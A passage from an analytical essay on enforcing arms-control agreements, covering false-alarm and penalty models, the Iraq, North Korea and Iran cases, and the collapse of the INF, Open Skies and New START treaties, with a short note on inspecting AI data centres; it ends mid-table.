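The calculation also assumes that the injured state carries out its threat. After A has collapsed, both states still gain 3 a period from B, so they have a good reason to keep it despite the violation. The Federation of American Scientists had made the same objection to threatening SALT over Ethiopia. In the model, linkage deters cheating only if the violator expects the other side to accept its own loss from ending B.

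### False alarms

The example so far has perfect inspectors. Now suppose that a false alarm occurs with probability *q* in each period, and that any false alarm ends both agreements. A state that complies receives the next period's benefits only if there is no false alarm, so *x* falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − *q*). This lowers the value of complying but leaves the value of cheating at 14.

| False alarms per period | Multiplier | Loss from cheating on both | Does the tied bargain hold? |
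|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 20.0 | Yes |
| 5% | 3.17 | 15.8 | Yes |
| 7.9% | 2.80 | 14.0 | Only just |
| 10% | 2.57 | 12.9 | No |

When the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, each state expects a false alarm to end the bargain before long and would rather cheat now. Agreement B alone could survive a rate of almost 29 per cent, but tying it to A lowers that limit to about 7.9 per cent.

The errors add up too. If each agreement has its own 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a period is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75 per cent, and the tied bargain fails. Even at a combined rate of 5 per cent, two honest states have only about a 60 per cent chance of keeping both agreements for ten periods (0.95<sup>10</sup>). The case for tying an AI agreement to trade therefore depends heavily on how often its audits would be wrong.

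Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem in cartels. Each company can see the market price but not what its rivals have sold, so it cannot tell whether a low price comes from cheating or from weak demand. If the companies ignored every low price, they would all cheat. They therefore respond with a price war of limited length, then return to high prices. In the model, price wars happen even though nobody has cheated, because the threat of a price war deters cheating only if the companies carry it out whenever the price falls too low.

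However, people may find it hard to return to cooperation. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory experiment in which monitoring helped participants cooperate, but their price wars looked more permanent than temporary. States may behave differently, but negotiators who want a suspension to be short would be wise to write its end into the treaty.

### Shorter penalties and stronger evidence

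A temporary penalty reduces the loss from a false alarm. Without any errors, agreement B alone would be worth 15 to each state, counting the current period and all later ones at today's value. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would be worth 12.5 if every alarm ended it permanently, and about 13.7 if every alarm suspended it for three periods. Neither state would gain by cheating under the three-period suspension. The states would have an average of 20 periods of cooperation before each suspension, so the agreement would operate about 87 per cent of the time, whereas under the permanent penalty a false alarm would eventually end it.

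But a short suspension deters less than a permanent one, so it suits agreements where a permanent one would deter more than necessary. The tied bargain has less of this margin, and at the same error rate it would need suspensions of at least nine periods. As the error rate approached 7.9 per cent, only a permanent penalty would deter cheating. Milder penalties reduce the harm from each mistake, but they do not raise the 7.9 per cent limit.

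Requiring more evidence before imposing a penalty can increase the penalty. Downs explains that when information is poor, states can set a higher standard of proof and keep the penalty heavy. Suppose the tied bargain fails at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The states adopt a stricter standard that cuts false alarms to 2 per cent but misses one real violation in ten. Cheating then raises a state's chance of losing the bargain from 2 to 90 per cent. The future of the bargain is worth about 18.5 today, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.88 × 18.5, or 16.3. This exceeds the gain of 14, so the bargain holds again.

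Waiting for stronger evidence is politically difficult because it exposes a leader to the charge of ignoring violations. Reagan's administration instead reported "probable" violations on evidence it called ambiguous. These findings did little harm as a basis for private questions, but ending a treaty because of them would have been much riskier.

Leaders may also prefer a limited penalty because they expect to need a way out themselves. Downs describes an argument that he and David Rocke made about GATT. Politicians wanted free trade most of the time but knew that in a bad recession they might have to protect an industry. They could not specify in advance when, and a clause allowing exceptions on demand would have invited abuse. So they accepted penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to tolerate in an emergency. Limited penalties are more dangerous in an arms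 agreement because one violation can do lasting harm. A country that tests a weapon keeps what it learned even if it stops testing, whereas it can remove a tariff once a recession ends.

### Penalties that keep states out

A harsh penalty may also deter even a state that intends to comply from joining. The state may fear a false accusation, or a future crisis in which complying would do it too much harm.

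Suppose both states join agreement A and deposit money from which the parties can collect a fine, *F*, as soon as they find a violation, after which the agreement continues. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an honest state expects to pay 0.05 × *F* in each period and gains 2, so it will join only if *F* is no more than 40. To deter a gain of 10 from cheating, *F* must be at least 10.5. A fine between 10.5 and 40 therefore deters cheating and still lets honest states join.

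If the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, deterrence requires a fine of at least 12.5, but an honest state will not accept one above 10, so no fine meets both conditions. In this example, a suitable fine exists only if the false-alarm rate is below about 17 per cent. More accurate inspection widens the range of suitable fines, while a heavier fine helps only if it stays within that range.

Negotiators can also make an agreement more flexible by giving it a fixed term, so that members can reconsider it after a few years. Like withdrawal and escalator clauses, a fixed term makes joining less risky, but a government may also use such provisions to escape its obligations when they become burdensome.

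Some critics of enforcement argued that it would keep treaties small and their members suspicious of one another. Downs replied with data on 21 environmental agreements, which suggested that enforcement hindered expansion less than the critics believed. Downs and colleagues also suggested that states might do better to begin with a few members that could accept strict rules. That may work for trade, but an arms agreement that leaves out the most important rival has little value, so negotiators may have to accept weaker penalties to bring that rival in.

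### What inspectors might learn

Better inspection would ease most of these problems, because inspectors would catch more cheats and accuse fewer honest states. But inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. They may learn how to attack a base while counting its missiles, or how a factory makes its other products. Chayes and Chayes note that when the Soviet Union finally accepted almost unlimited inspections in 1987, the United States retreated from its own demand for them.

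The danger varies with the technology. Long-range missiles look unlike most civilian equipment and have few other uses, so satellites can count many of their launchers and inspectors can check the rest without visiting many civilian sites. Inspection is hardest when the civilian and military versions look alike and the technology is used almost everywhere in a country. Inspectors must then look more closely to tell forbidden activities from permitted ones, which exposes more secrets to them.

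Data centres have both of these problems. The same chips can run a shopping service, train a commercial model or do military computing. An inspector who examines the computations closely enough to identify a forbidden training run might also see customers' data or learn how a company trains its models. If a government refuses that access, the other parties have to judge compliance on weaker evidence. They can act on that evidence and risk more false alarms, or demand stronger proof and let more violations pass.

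## Iraq, North Korea and Iran: penalties written into the agreement

The INF Treaty and START contained no penalties, so a government that discovered a violation had to work out its response afterwards. In three later cases, those of Iraq, North Korea and Iran, governments settled more of the response in advance. They offered each country something it badly wanted and wrote down what it had to do to get or keep it.

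### Iraq and the oil embargo

The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year, but the Council kept the ban and set terms for ending it in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and everything connected with nuclear weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would supervise most of this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would handle the nuclear programme.

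Under paragraph 22, other countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council had approved a compensation fund for the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed, with no other conditions. Paragraph 21 was much vaguer about when the ban on sales to Iraq would end. The Council would review that ban every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices".

Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, and the inspectors had 45 days to plan the weapons' removal and another 45 to carry out the plan. But the embargo would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming, so the United States could keep it in place indefinitely with its veto.

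American leaders soon suggested that the sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed. In May 1991 President Bush said he did not want to lift them while Saddam Hussein was in power. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in 1997 that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift them if Iraq met its weapons obligations. President Clinton said later that year that they would last as long as Saddam did. These statements added a condition that was not in paragraph 22 of Security Council Resolution 687, Saddam's departure, which he would never accept. If the embargo was going to stay whatever he did about his weapons, it gave him little reason to disarm or to avoid cheating.

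Members of the Council disagreed about when the resolution allowed sanctions to be lifted. The National Institute for Public Policy reports that France and Russia wanted to lift them in stages as Iraq made progress, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head, called this ambiguity "the fatal flaw in the original resolution". Hans Blix, who led the IAEA and later UNSCOM's successor, thought Iraq had made each concession on inspections in response to the prospect of sanctions relief. In August 1991 Saddam complained in a recorded conversation that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread".

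Saddam had not given up everything, and American statements do not explain all of his conduct. Iraq's first declaration, a month before Bush's remark, falsely denied any biological or nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that he had meant to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended. He also wanted Iran, his main enemy, to believe that he was still dangerous.

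The same investigators found that Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991. Iraq had therefore made the larger sacrifice but could not prove it, because it had destroyed the weapons without inspectors present and had also destroyed many of the records. A credible promise of sanctions relief might have made more difference here, by giving Saddam a reason to document the destruction.

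By mid-1995 Iraq was pressing UNSCOM for a favourable report. Then Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials, afraid of what he would reveal, admitted that they had produced biological weapons and planned a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon. The inspectors wondered what else Iraq was hiding and searched harder. It must have seemed to the Iraqi government that telling the truth only prolonged the embargo.

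The embargo was also weakening. From 1996 a programme let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, and Iraq used it to bribe foreign officials and reward friendly governments. According to Blix's figures, Iraq's annual imports fell from $7.6 billion in 1990 to about $1 billion in the next five years, but reached $13.7 billion in 2000. Russia wanted Iraq to repay at least $7 billion in debts, and France wanted access to Iraqi oil. Roberts wrote in 2001 that the Council could enforce arms control only if the major powers cared enough about it to cooperate, and they increasingly did not in Iraq's case.

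In March 1998 the UN Security Council endorsed a compromise on inspecting eight presidential sites and threatened the "severest consequences" if Iraq denied access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. That December UNSCOM reported new obstruction, although the IAEA said it was getting the cooperation it needed. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for 70 hours, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. The National Institute for Public Policy, which generally favours firm responses, considers the bombing counterproductive.

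Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when an invasion looked likely. The inspectors found no active nuclear programme but could not account for all of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and then found that virtually nothing was left.

### North Korea: fuel for a freeze

The agreement with North Korea relied more on rewards. In 1985 North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five states from having nuclear weapons. In 1992 it declared 90 grams of plutonium to the IAEA, and inspectors found discrepancies in its figures. When they asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the notice a day before it took effect. The crisis lasted 18 months and ended with the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994,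 as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* recounts.

North Korea agreed to freeze a working reactor, a partly built plant for extracting plutonium and two larger unfinished reactors, according to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the international consortium that carried out the deal. In return, it would receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and then 500,000 tons a year, according to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security. By 2003, KEDO would also build two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons, and the oil would continue until the first was finished.

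The agreement tied each benefit to a step by North Korea. The oil made up for the electricity that North Korea lost through the freeze. North Korea would allow full inspection once a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and would finish dismantling its own plants when the new reactors were ready. Neither side had to give up everything first, and each could stop if the other did. But a delay on one side postponed the other's duties. KEDO poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002 and never completed either one, so North Korea never reached the point where it had to allow full inspection.

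In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which is another route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans had admitted it in private, but North Korea later denied this. The Agreed Framework explicitly restricted only plutonium, but it also required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment.

KEDO's board found North Korea in breach of its nuclear obligations and stopped the oil shipments, starting in December. North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants, broke the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served all but one day of it in 1993. China kept the Security Council from considering whether this was legal.

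### Was it right to stop the oil?

Critics argue that the United States gave up a working freeze in response to a programme that was still years from producing a bomb. Inspectors lived beside the plutonium plants and could see that they were idle. About 8,000 used fuel rods were in storage, with enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen weapons, and the two unfinished reactors could eventually have produced enough for dozens more each year. North Korea extracted the plutonium from the rods after the inspectors left, and used plutonium in its first nuclear test in October 2006.

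On the other hand, it was hard to justify paying a government that was secretly breaking the deal. The payments would have freed up money for enrichment, and could have taught North Korea that it could violate agreements without penalty. An American president would also have struggled to get the money from Congress. Later evidence supported the accusation. In 2010 North Korea showed an American scientist a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The National Institute for Public Policy thinks that years of American concessions had encouraged North Korea to expect more.

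Both arguments have force, but KEDO could have chosen a narrower response. North Korea received the oil in return for the plutonium freeze, which it was observing, and was to get the new reactors in return for later steps. KEDO stopped the oil first and continued work on the reactors for another year. Suspending the reactors first would have penalised North Korea for enrichment while leaving it a reason to keep the freeze. We cannot know whether North Korea would have accepted this, but it would have lost more by expelling the inspectors if the oil had still been arriving.

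A separate dispute held up the next agreement. In September 2005 North Korea promised in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons, under the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". Four days earlier, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering money, and about $25 million in North Korean funds was frozen as a result. North Korea refused to carry out the agreement until it got the money back, which took until June 2007. Inspectors then returned to its main nuclear site, but the talks broke down over verification, and North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

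### How Iran's sanctions could snap back

The negotiators of the July 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a chance to avoid the problem seen in Iraq, where any permanent member of the UN Security Council could block sanctions relief, and the opposite problem, where Russia or China could block new penalties. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. It also agreed that for 15 years it would hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and it accepted unusually close inspection. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

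The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and suspended the effect of six earlier resolutions against Iran. A procedure known as snapback could restore the suspended penalties.

| Step | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commission | 15 days | A party complains to a commission of all the parties |
| Ministers or advisers | 15 days | Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both consider the complaint |
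| Joint commission again | 5 days | The commission considers the board's opinion, which is not binding |
| Notice to the Council | No fixed limit | A party that is still dissatisfied reports "significant non-performance" |
| Vote | 30 days | The Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief |
| Return of sanctions | The end of the 30th day | The six old resolutions apply again unless the Council has voted to continue the relief |

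A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran if Britain had proposed them in the usual way. Under snapback, the Council would instead vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution to bring the sanctions back, and a Russian veto would have the same effect. If nobody proposed a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.

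One dissatisfied party could therefore restore all the sanctions on its own judgement, without a finding by the IAEA. This made the threat hard to block, but it made a false or trivial accusation dangerous. The procedure offered no milder penalty. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, so any party that used snapback had to expect to lose the nuclear limits as well.

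### The American exit in 2018

The United States left the deal without using snapback. When President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump objected to parts of the deal, especially the expiry dates of its limits, and to Iran's ballistic missiles and support for armed groups in the Middle East, which the deal did not cover. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands for a new agreement, including that Iran withdraw its forces from Syria.

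This was inward linkage. Trump's supporters could point out that sanctions relief gave Iran money for the activities they feared, so keeping the subjects apart had a drawback. But the American exit took away Iran's reward for complying, because the United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European companies left. The negotiators had written a powerful penalty for Iranian violations into the agreement, but none for an American withdrawal.

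Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in stages from mid-2019. It enriched uranium to 60 per cent in 2021 and reduced the inspectors' access. Britain, France and Germany began the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the complaint to the Security Council. The United States tried to use snapback that August, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the claim, and President Biden dropped it the next year.

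### Europe uses snapback

The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. In June that year Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States bombed three of them. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The European governments offered to delay snapback for six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They were not satisfied with Iran's answer and notified the Council on 28 August.

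On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine opposed it and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later. Both measures fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so nobody had to use a veto. The UN sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time.

Russia and China said that the Europeans had not followed the dispute procedure properly, and refused to recognise the result. By late October, they and Iran maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired, while Western governments treated the old sanctions as binding. The voting rule could restore the sanctions in law but could not make Russia and China enforce them.

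Inspections also suffered. On 9 September, during the 30-day period, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume them. Iran warned that the arrangement would lapse if sanctions returned, and formally ended it in November after the IAEA's board demanded more information. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites that autumn but not the bombed enrichment plants. They could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during talks on a new agreement.

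The European decision, like the decision to stop North Korea's oil, was a penalty followed by a loss of inspection. But the Europeans had less to lose, because by August 2025 Iran had long exceeded its limits and had already shut inspectors out of the sites that mattered most, whereas North Korea's plutonium plants were idle and under observation in 2002. The expiry date also gave the Europeans a reason to act before they knew whether the Cairo arrangement would work. A right to extend that date without everyone's agreement would have let them wait.

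### Four cases compared

The National Institute for Public Policy asked the same twelve questions about Versailles, Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Some covered the violator's type of government, what the violator hoped to gain, and whether it had accepted the agreement freely. Others covered verification, how easily the violator could hide its conduct, and how blatant and serious the violation was. The rest covered the responses, including divisions among the enforcers, the use of rewards, the violator's defences and which side had more at stake.

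| Case | How the violator accepted the terms | What seemed to influence it most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | Under duress | The threat of occupation in the 1920s | Germany rearmed |
| Krasnoyarsk | Willingly | Steady American pressure and the hope of better relations | The Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| Iraq | Under duress | The threat of invasion in late 2002 | Invasion |
| North Korea | Partly under pressure, and as a temporary expedient | Possible American military action in 1994, combined with rewards | North Korea built nuclear weapons |

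The study concludes that the difference in stakes and resolve between the violator and the other parties may matter most. In the three failures, the violator usually cared more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. The study also finds that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat, that states resist terms imposed on them, and that two-party agreements are easier to enforce. It suggests that the threat of force may work best where compliance is hardest to get, but it calls the price of invading Iraq "enormous". It recommends that the United States reject agreements that do not serve its interests, and plan its responses to likely violations before signing the rest.

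The study reflects the institute's general scepticism of arms control. It expresses doubt that the United States gained much security from the ABM Treaty or SALT II. One of the two senior reviewers, Robert Joseph, had recently co-written an article on North Korea policy called "Cheney Was Right". The study says events proved the opponents of concessions to North Korea right, but acknowledges that refusing to negotiate under President Obama achieved no more.

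Four cases are too few to support general rules, particularly since the authors chose only cases of violation, a limitation they acknowledge. The finding about two-party agreements rests mainly on Krasnoyarsk, where Gorbachev's change of policy is at least as good an explanation. None of the twelve questions covers whether the enforcers kept their own promises, although Iraq had reason to doubt that the embargo would end and North Korea's reactors were years late. The study appeared in June 2018, a month after the United States left the Iran deal, but discussed the deal mainly in terms of the danger that Iran would cheat.

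## 1999 to 2026: the end of the treaties with Russia

Iraq, North Korea and Iran were much weaker than the countries that tried to enforce agreements with them. Russia had as many nuclear weapons as the United States and a veto in the Security Council, so other governments could not impose terms on it and could only decide what to do with the treaties they shared with it. By February 2026 the United States and Russia had no treaty left that limited the size of their forces.

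### Troops in Georgia and Moldova

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The limits applied to each alliance as a whole, which made little sense once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and some of its members had joined NATO. In Istanbul in November 1999, the parties signed a revised treaty with separate limits for each country. At the same meeting, Russia promised to withdraw its troops from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to close some of its bases in Georgia.

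NATO's members refused to ratify the revised treaty until Russia had kept these promises. This was inward linkage, though the two subjects were closely related because the revised treaty required a country's consent before another could station forces there. Russia ratified the treaty in 2004 and argued that its troops in Georgia and Moldova were a matter between it and those two countries.

The link may have had some effect. In 2005 Russia agreed with Georgia to close two large bases, and it left the second in November 2007. But it kept more than a thousand troops in Transnistria, a breakaway part of Moldova, so NATO's members still did not ratify.

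The delay also gave Russia a grievance. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO in 2004, but the old treaty did not cover them and they could join only the revised one. Russia complained that NATO could put any number of tanks in the three countries. In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the old treaty and stopped sending data and accepting inspections.

The treaty allowed a party to withdraw but had no provision for suspending it. NATO members kept sending Russia their data for almost four years, hoping it would return to the treaty, but most stopped in November 2011. By then Russia had fought a war with Georgia and stationed troops permanently in two breakaway Georgian regions. Withholding the revised treaty could influence Russia only while Russia wanted it, and Russia seems to have wanted it much less by 2007 than in 1999.

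### How Russia hid the 9M729

The INF Treaty banned all American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. Russia broke the treaty with the 9M729, a cruise missile fired from a truck. The missile looks much like the 9M728, a shorter-range missile that the treaty allowed.

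American intelligence officials explained in November 2018 how Russia had concealed the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

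Russia denied this. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers and journalists, and said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. The visitors could not verify that limit, because a missile's range depends mainly on its engine and fuel, which they could not examine.

The United States could not send inspectors to check, because the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after 13 years. Nelson (2019), in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control*, thinks the treaty lost much of its value then, because states increasingly value these agreements for the information they provide. She expects states to be less likely to leave a treaty that gives them more access. But the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, although it had the most intrusive inspections of any agreement. INF inspectors might have missed the 9M729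 anyway, because they had mostly visited declared missile sites, and another company was developing this missile.

### The debate of 2014

When the United States made its accusation in 2014, Acton proposed the measured response described earlier, with radar airships in Eastern Europe and no retaliation through New START. He thought the United States could safely respond this way because it did not need the banned missiles. It already had cruise missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, he noted, and could put ballistic missiles at sea too if it ever needed them.

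Thomas Moore, a former Republican arms-control adviser in the Senate, wanted a harder response. Writing in War on the Rocks, he said people who praised Reagan's patience forgot that he had first deployed new missiles in Europe. Reagan had offered to cancel the Pershing II if Moscow gave up its own missiles, and deployed it when Moscow refused. Under the treaty that followed, the Soviet Union removed four warheads for every American one. Moore criticised President Obama for still seeking deeper nuclear cuts while Russia was breaking an existing agreement.

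Moore's best argument was that each Russian missile mattered more because the INF Treaty allowed none, whereas ten extra missiles change little under a treaty that allows 1,000. He also pointed out that, even under Acton's plan, the United States could publish little more than the accusation, because it had learned of the violation from sources too sensitive to reveal. A government in that position, he wrote, may end up behaving as if the limit still mattered when it no longer does.

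The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both opposed leaving the INF Treaty in 2014, because only Russia had a banned missile ready and so only Russia would gain. Moore added that this could change. He also warned Washington not to suggest that Russia could make up for the violation by leaving Ukraine. This warning is an argument against one kind of linkage, because a government that trades a violation for something else has in effect accepted the violation.

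They disagreed mainly over whether Russia could be persuaded to stay in the INF Treaty. Optimists cited the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow had eventually dismantled. Moore replied that Moscow had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than Washington did, but that nobody knew whether it wanted the INF Treaty at all. Events supported him. Threatening to end a treaty puts little pressure on a state that wants to be rid of it, and Russia had long disliked the INF Treaty.

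Reagan's example was also less useful than Moore suggested. When Reagan deployed the Pershing II in 1983, no treaty prohibited it and several NATO governments had agreed to accept American missiles. In 2014 the United States could research such a missile, but testing one would have broken the treaty.

### What Washington tried, 2014 to 2019

For three years the Obama administration relied mainly on meetings and public criticism. It never sent the airships to Europe. One broke loose in Maryland in October 2015 and drifted into Pennsylvania, and Congress soon cut the programme's funding.

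In December 2017, after Russia had started deploying the 9M729 missile, the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies that had worked on it. The companies probably had little American business to lose. The administration also began research, which the INF Treaty allowed, on an American equivalent.

The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission for such disputes, and either country could call a meeting. The commission met in November 2016, more than two years after the public accusation, and again in December 2017. *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (Sokov, 2025) names the failure to use the commission properly as one reason for the treaty's collapse, but accepts that the treaty might have collapsed anyway. Moore blamed Russia, which claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles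 but by 2014 had not called a meeting to discuss them.

More meetings would probably not have led Russia to admit a violation, but they might have led to a trade in which Russian experts inspected the launchers in Romania and Americans inspected the 9M729. Russia proposed something like this in 2020, after the treaty had ended.

Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China, which had never joined and had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. In December, with the support of the NATO allies, the United States declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left on 2 August, after the six months' notice the treaty required. Sixteen days later it tested a cruise missile the treaty would have banned.

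We cannot tell from these events whether Acton's or Moore's approach would have worked, because the United States followed neither until it was about to leave the treaty. For five years it neither cancelled the military advantage of the new missile nor threatened Russia with a serious loss. Nelson proposes sorting violations by seriousness in advance and having responses follow almost automatically once a consultative body finds that a party has crossed a threshold. This would have avoided some of the delay. But each party had an equal voice in the Special Verification Commission, so Russia could have blocked a finding against itself. Automatic responses work only if the accused party cannot block the body's findings and the accuser is willing to show the body its evidence.

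After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did. NATO dismissed the promise because it believed the 9M729 was already in Europe. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025.

In *No Losers*, an essay on the future of arms control, Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He thinks cheating is less risky for a state without a free press or rival political parties, and that it can be a sign that the military balance has shifted since the two sides made the agreement. In that case, if the other side wants the limits to last, it may have to renegotiate them as well as complain about the breach.

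### Open Skies

The United States responded more quickly to a dispute over the Open Skies Treaty. The treaty, in force since 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also kept flights away from its border with the breakaway regions of Georgia.

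In 2017 the United States announced that it would limit the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and stop letting Russian crews stay overnight at some US air bases. This response was close to the original violation in kind and size, and easy to reverse. In February 2020 Russia allowed one flight over Kaliningrad to go slightly beyond 500 kilometres, which may have been a small concession. But it had refused a flight over a large military exercise in September 2019, and it kept the restriction near Georgia.

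Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. Russia followed in December 2021. Until Russia left, its aircraft could still photograph American bases in Europe, although American aircraft could no longer fly over Russia. The United States lost little by leaving because its satellites were better than the treaty's cameras. Its smaller allies, which had asked it to stay, lost more because the flights had given them pictures of their own.

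### New START survives the INF breach

The United States never made New START depend on Russia's conduct under the INF Treaty. The Trump administration hesitated to extend New START because it wanted China to join a new agreement and wanted limits on all nuclear warheads, including short-range ones. American and Russian working groups discussed this in the summer and autumn of 2020 and, according to Sokov, came close to success.

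New START allowed one extension of up to five years. Within two weeks of taking office, Biden agreed with Putin to use all five, which extended the treaty to 5 February 2026. Critics disliked that the extension rewarded Russia despite the 9M729, the missile that breached the INF Treaty, but it also kept both sides' notifications going through the first year of the war in Ukraine. If the United States had let New START expire in 2021 to punish that breach, it would have known less about Russian nuclear forces when the war began.

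### From blocked inspections to suspension

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, and complained that its inspectors could not get to the United States because of Western restrictions on visas and flights. Russia relied on a clause that let a country temporarily exempt a facility from inspection. The United States replied that the clause was for particular problems at particular sites and could not be used to exempt every site at once.

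Up to this point the two governments had argued only about the treaty itself. That changed in November, when Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission in Egypt four days before it was to begin. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia then refused to set a new date because of American statements and actions over Ukraine. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance.

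The Russian Foreign Ministry replied on 8 February that any concession on New START would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington gave up its hostile policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported.

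Putin's decision was partly meant to apply pressure, but he also had a practical argument. Ukrainian drones had struck a base for Russian long-range bombers in December 2022, and he accused the West of helping to plan such attacks. A government at war has some reason to keep inspectors from a hostile country away from bases under attack. But New START inspectors visited sites whose locations both sides already knew, and Russia had stopped inspections four months before the drone attack.

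The suspension failed as a way to pressure the United States. The Biden administration said that the war did not excuse Russia from the treaty and that the suspension would not reduce US support for Ukraine. The administration valued inspections, but it cared more about the outcome of the war.

Lawyers also objected to Russia's suspension of New START. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States had not committed a material breach that would justify suspension under general treaty law. The State Department therefore called the suspension "legally invalid" and said that Russia was still bound by all its obligations under the treaty. This position allowed the United States to respond with countermeasures while keeping the treaty in force.

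### The American countermeasures

The United States responded in two stages. In March 2023 it withheld the database of nuclear bases, missiles, bombers and deployed warheads that each side owed the other every March and September. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that U.S. officials met the Russians again in late May and found them unwilling to change course. On 1 June the United States stopped sending daily notifications of where its missiles and launchers were, and stopped sharing telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas, refused new ones and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft, as The Garden Island's *U.S. retaliates for Russia's suspension of New START treaty* (2023) reported.

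Each of these steps matched something Russia had already stopped doing. The United States told Russia about them in advance.

| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads and launchers | Promised to keep them until the treaty expired | Kept them |
| Notice of ballistic missile launches, under a separate agreement of 1988 | Continued | Continued |
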